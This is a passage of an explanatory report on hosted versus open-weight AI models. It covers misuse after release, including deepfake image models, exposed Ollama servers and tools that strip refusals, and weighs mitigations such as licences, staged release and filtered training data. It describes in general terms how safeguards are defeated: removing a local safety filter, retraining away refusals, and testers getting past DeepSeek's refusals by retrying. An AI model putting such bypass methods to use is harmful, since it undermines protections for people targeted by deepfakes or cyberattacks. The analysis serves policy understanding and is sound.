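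The order also called for a study of models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The agency weighed marginal risks and benefits and concluded there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, though it did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July called for the government to encourage open-weight models.

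A model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is a better test than whether somebody could misuse it, but it depends on the baseline. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, working draft, July 2026) states that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. On that basis, someone could argue that one more model of similar ability adds little risk. But if each release is slightly more capable than the last and developers compare it only with the last, each step can look harmless while the total risk grows. Assessors need to consider the risk added by the whole series of releases as well as by the newest one.

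The same test should apply to benefits. If the journalist could have built his plane alert with a hosted model, the alert is weak evidence for releasing another set of weights.

### Hosted and open-weight models compared

Zittrain's five features of generative technology show where the choice between hosted and open-weight models makes a difference:

| Feature | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
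|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Makes many difficult tasks easier; the strongest models are usually hosted | Also high, though usually somewhat behind the best hosted models |
| Adaptability | Users can give it new tasks and build programs on it, within the provider's limits | Users can also retrain it or remove its safeguards |
| Ease of mastery | Anyone who can write a request can begin | Just as easy once someone has set it up; retraining takes more skill |
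| Accessibility | Needs an account and the provider's permission | Anyone can download it, but large models need expensive or rented computers |
| Transferability | Users can share instructions and programs, which stop working if the provider withdraws the model | Users can pass on the whole altered model, and nobody can withdraw every copy |

Closing a model's weights does not stop "the street" from finding its own uses for it, because a hosted model is often easier for a beginner to put to an unexpected use. The main difference is that a skilled user can change an open-weight model itself and give the result to people without that skill. A doctor could adapt a model to a neglected language this way, and a criminal could strip out its safeguards.

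### One premise, opposite policies

If nobody can foresee how people will use a model, the unknown uses include both good and bad ones. In February 2023, in another remark that Willison reproduces, Clark complained about companies that built remarkable systems and were then too nervous to let people use them. He gave the example of an AI system for generating music and wrote, "The future is here – and it's locked up in a datacenter." By March he was warning about GPT-4's unknown harms. The two remarks are consistent, because not knowing what a model is good for makes both releasing it and withholding it riskier.

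Each side needs further premises to get from the maxim to a policy. Advocates of caution usually add that releasing a model too early is worse than waiting too long, because a developer can still release a delayed model but cannot take back a released one. Advocates of openness can answer that waiting also does lasting damage if it lets a few companies become so dominant that nobody can challenge them. They are also more likely to believe that defenders will make better use of a new model than attackers, and that a rival will soon release something similar anyway. People could in principle settle some of these disagreements with evidence, for example by measuring how quickly organisations repair their software after a new model appears.

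The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories of the Microsoft letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before they release a model. If important uses are unforeseeable, neither harm nor safety can be fully proven when a developer has to decide. Whichever side has the burden of proof then loses, and Gibson's maxim gives no reason to put that burden on either side.

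## What have people done with released AI models, and can makers limit it?

People have used AI models to make sexual images of women without their consent, to read a coded letter from the Napoleonic Wars and to rebuild the source code of video games. The makers foresaw the most harmful of these uses. They can still respond to misuse after release if they host the model, but if they release its weights, they have to do almost everything beforehand. The measures they have tried so far on open-weight models mostly make misuse harder or delay it.

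### Stable Diffusion

In August 2022 the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Anyone could download it and run it at home. OpenAI already had a similar model, DALL-E 2, but kept it on its own servers and blocked pornography, violent images and pictures of celebrities, according to Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022).

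Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software came with a "safety classifier" that filtered out unwanted images. Because the classifier ran on users' computers, they could adjust or remove it.

Misuse of Stable Diffusion began before its official release. Stability AI first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). A copy leaked, and people on the forum 4chan used it to make nude images, the French news site ActuIA reported. Two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with the model.

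Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had already discussed fake images before the release with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose article appeared in the Taipei Times. He thought people would learn to distrust pictures, and that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". He was more worried that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" would control AI. He also expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions, which would still leave 10,000 without them in every million.

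Olson added in a footnote that someone with many photographs of Donald Trump could retrain the model to produce more convincing pictures of him. Users later did this to thousands of people, nearly all of them women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined two websites where people share altered models, Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all apparently meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also checked a smaller set by hand and identified about 2,080 deepfake models, 96 percent of which depicted women. Some of those depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

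Only 2,804 people had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, which were downloaded more than 5,000 times per uploader on average. Unlike the farm car, these models could be passed from one user to many others.

The researchers worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons made no images. They therefore could not tell how many images people had made or how many were sexual. Downloads don't measure this, because someone might never use a model they download, or might make thousands of images with it. About 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but that probably understates their sexual use, because Civitai bans suggestive images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the tag. The study also missed models that people shared privately.

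### Counting the misuse of open language models

There is even less evidence of how people use open-weight language models, since most of that use happens on their own computers. Researchers can get some evidence by studying computers whose owners have left them open to the internet. For their joint study *Silent Brothers*, SentinelOne and the security company Censys scanned for 293 days for Ollama, a program that runs AI models on a user's own machine. They found 175,108 computers that outsiders could reach.

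The researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for about a quarter of the models they observed, according to a January 2026 Reuters report republished by the trade magazine Carrier Management. They judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9 percent of all the models observed. Another 23 percent or so had readable instructions that the researchers did not consider harmful, and the remaining 75 percent are unknown. The figures therefore don't show that 7.5 percent of open models serve harmful ends, or that 98 percent are harmless.

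A model's instructions are also weak evidence of how people use it. Fraudsters may use a model with ordinary instructions, and nobody may have been hurt by one whose instructions look alarming. Careful criminals probably wouldn't leave their computers open to strangers. The study is stronger evidence that outsiders can use an exposed model to write spam or fraudulent emails while its owner pays for the electricity.

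People have also altered released models so that they no longer refuse requests. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. The increase shows that altering models has become easier and more popular, but it doesn't measure harm, and many of the uploads may be near-copies or have hardly any users.

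The evidence of harm in the NPR report is anecdotal. Someone in a chat room that supported the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. There are also legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The tool's developer told NPR that criminal use was "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". This is close to Gibson's maxim, although the developer did not quote it.

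### Ciphers and video games

Some striking unplanned uses of AI in 2026 involved hosted models rather than open weights. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's hosted model GPT-6 Astra to decipher, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. He told the news agency AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Others used hosted models from Anthropic. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

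This is probably the closest AI has come to the cheerful version of the maxim. Church, who worked in AI but was an amateur code-breaker, solved a problem that historians had been too busy to attempt. But a fellow code-breaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo himself had "mixed feelings" about seeing such difficult problems solved so easily.

The video-game case caused more bitterness. Hobbyists have long decompiled games, working backwards from the finished program to recreate its source code, so that they can move old games to new machines, modify them or preserve them. A moderately large game used to take a team years. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that hosted tools and tracked the progress of these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's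 administrator named GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that had made the work easy. People with AI subscriptions were taking unfinished projects, completing them with AI and rushing out poor versions.

The volunteers on decomp.dev were repurposing other companies' games, often in a copyright grey area. Newcomers then repurposed the volunteers' work and drove them out. Both groups belong to Gibson's "street", though the term suggests a single group with a shared interest.

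Neither case shows that open weights are unnecessary. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness and chose its examples to support that cause, but a hosted model could not provide the diagnosis without a signal.

### What the makers foresaw

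The maxim, in its 1989 form, is about uses that makers "never imagined". That describes few of these cases well:

| Use | Type of model | Did the makers foresee it? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Open-weight | Yes, at least in general terms | Stability AI supplied a filter that users could remove |
| Removing refusals | Open-weight | Yes; it was a well-known risk by 2023 | Developers kept releasing weights |
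| Solving old ciphers | Hosted | Perhaps not these ciphers, but researchers were already building AI for the purpose | They had no reason to stop it |
| Rebuilding game code | Hosted | They sold the models for coding, and copying software is an obvious extension | They apparently let it continue |

The most harmful uses were the easiest to predict. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that laboratories have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, though they are not responsible for every later misuse. By that standard, a developer whose image model can produce realistic nudes should have anticipated that people would use it to make deepfakes.

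AI makers have sometimes failed to predict what their models would be able to do, whereas the manufacturer of an aerosol can knows that it sprays, even if it doesn't foresee graffiti. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws in software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also became much better at exploiting those flaws, which Z.ai had not aimed for. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, compared with 24.4 percent for its predecessor.

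### Accounts, licences and hosting sites

Providers of hosted models can restrict who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software. These controls are imperfect, and NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. But a provider can tighten its controls after an incident.

Developers of open-weight models depend more on refusals, which may be weak even before anyone removes them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but that testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. TechInformed reported that when American and British government agencies tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting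 offensive hacking.

Licences are even weaker, because a developer can rarely tell who is breaking them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the models' licence prohibited this.

The websites that distribute altered models have more power to limit misuse. In the set that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, Civitai hosted 1,884 deepfake models and Hugging Face hosted 197. Hugging Face forbids content that depicts people without their consent. Civitai had rules about the pictures on display but did not clearly forbid the models. The comparison is rough because the two sites attract different users and the researchers selected models from them in different ways. Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and the researchers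 found no models there for making realistic images of minors.

A website can make a harmful model harder to find by taking it down, but it cannot delete the copies that people already have. Determined distributors can also move to other sites. The developer NPR interviewed was already working to make sure the tool for removing refusals stayed available in case sites such as Hugging Face took down altered models.

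### Staged release

Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Delays of this length give testers time to look for known dangers, and perhaps to warn the makers of vulnerable software, but are too short to reveal much about how the public will use a model. Both companies also announced the timing in advance, which makes it awkward to cancel a release if the tests go badly.

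The first stage must also be secure. Stability AI's research release lasted at most about two weeks, and the model still leaked to the public early.

### Filtered training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. A user cannot simply switch off this kind of filter, as they could a refusal, because the model never learned the material.

Stability AI tried to limit misuse in November 2022 by removing sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Mostaque thought a model that could draw both children and pornography was too dangerous. Some users accused the company of censorship (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*). Users also did not have to switch to the new version. More than two years later, Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading the older version 1.5 from Hugging Face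 over 3 million times a month.

Moonshot did something similar with hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data but kept general coding tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel.

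Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 percent of the hacking tasks without the filter and 81 percent in the released version, compared with 33.3 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. It doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 percent of the tasks, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

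Moonshot defends the release by saying it did not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability. It reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. If that is right, the release added little risk. But Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and the result doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill with further training. Users could add a new face to an image model with as few as 20 photographs, though restoring a broad skill such as hacking would presumably take more data and money.

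The filter may have had a limited effect because hacking and programming overlap so much. A model that can find and repair errors in code has much of what it needs to exploit them. Developers can probably remove a more self-contained subject with less damage to useful skills. NPR reports early research suggesting that filtering out material on biological weapons can reduce how often a model gives harmful answers.

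### The lag behind closed models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind.

These figures are for general ability, and the lag in hacking may differ. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested them on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks with no active defenders. The gap on the hardest tasks can also be wider than the average. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in the American and British tests, higher than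 every earlier open-weight model. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. This works only if defenders have access to those models and act quickly. A software company might repair a flaw within days, but a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system gets little protection from a three-month lag. Attackers who get past the safeguards on a hosted model don't have to wait.

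Open-weight models may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that got about as far in the attack seven months later.
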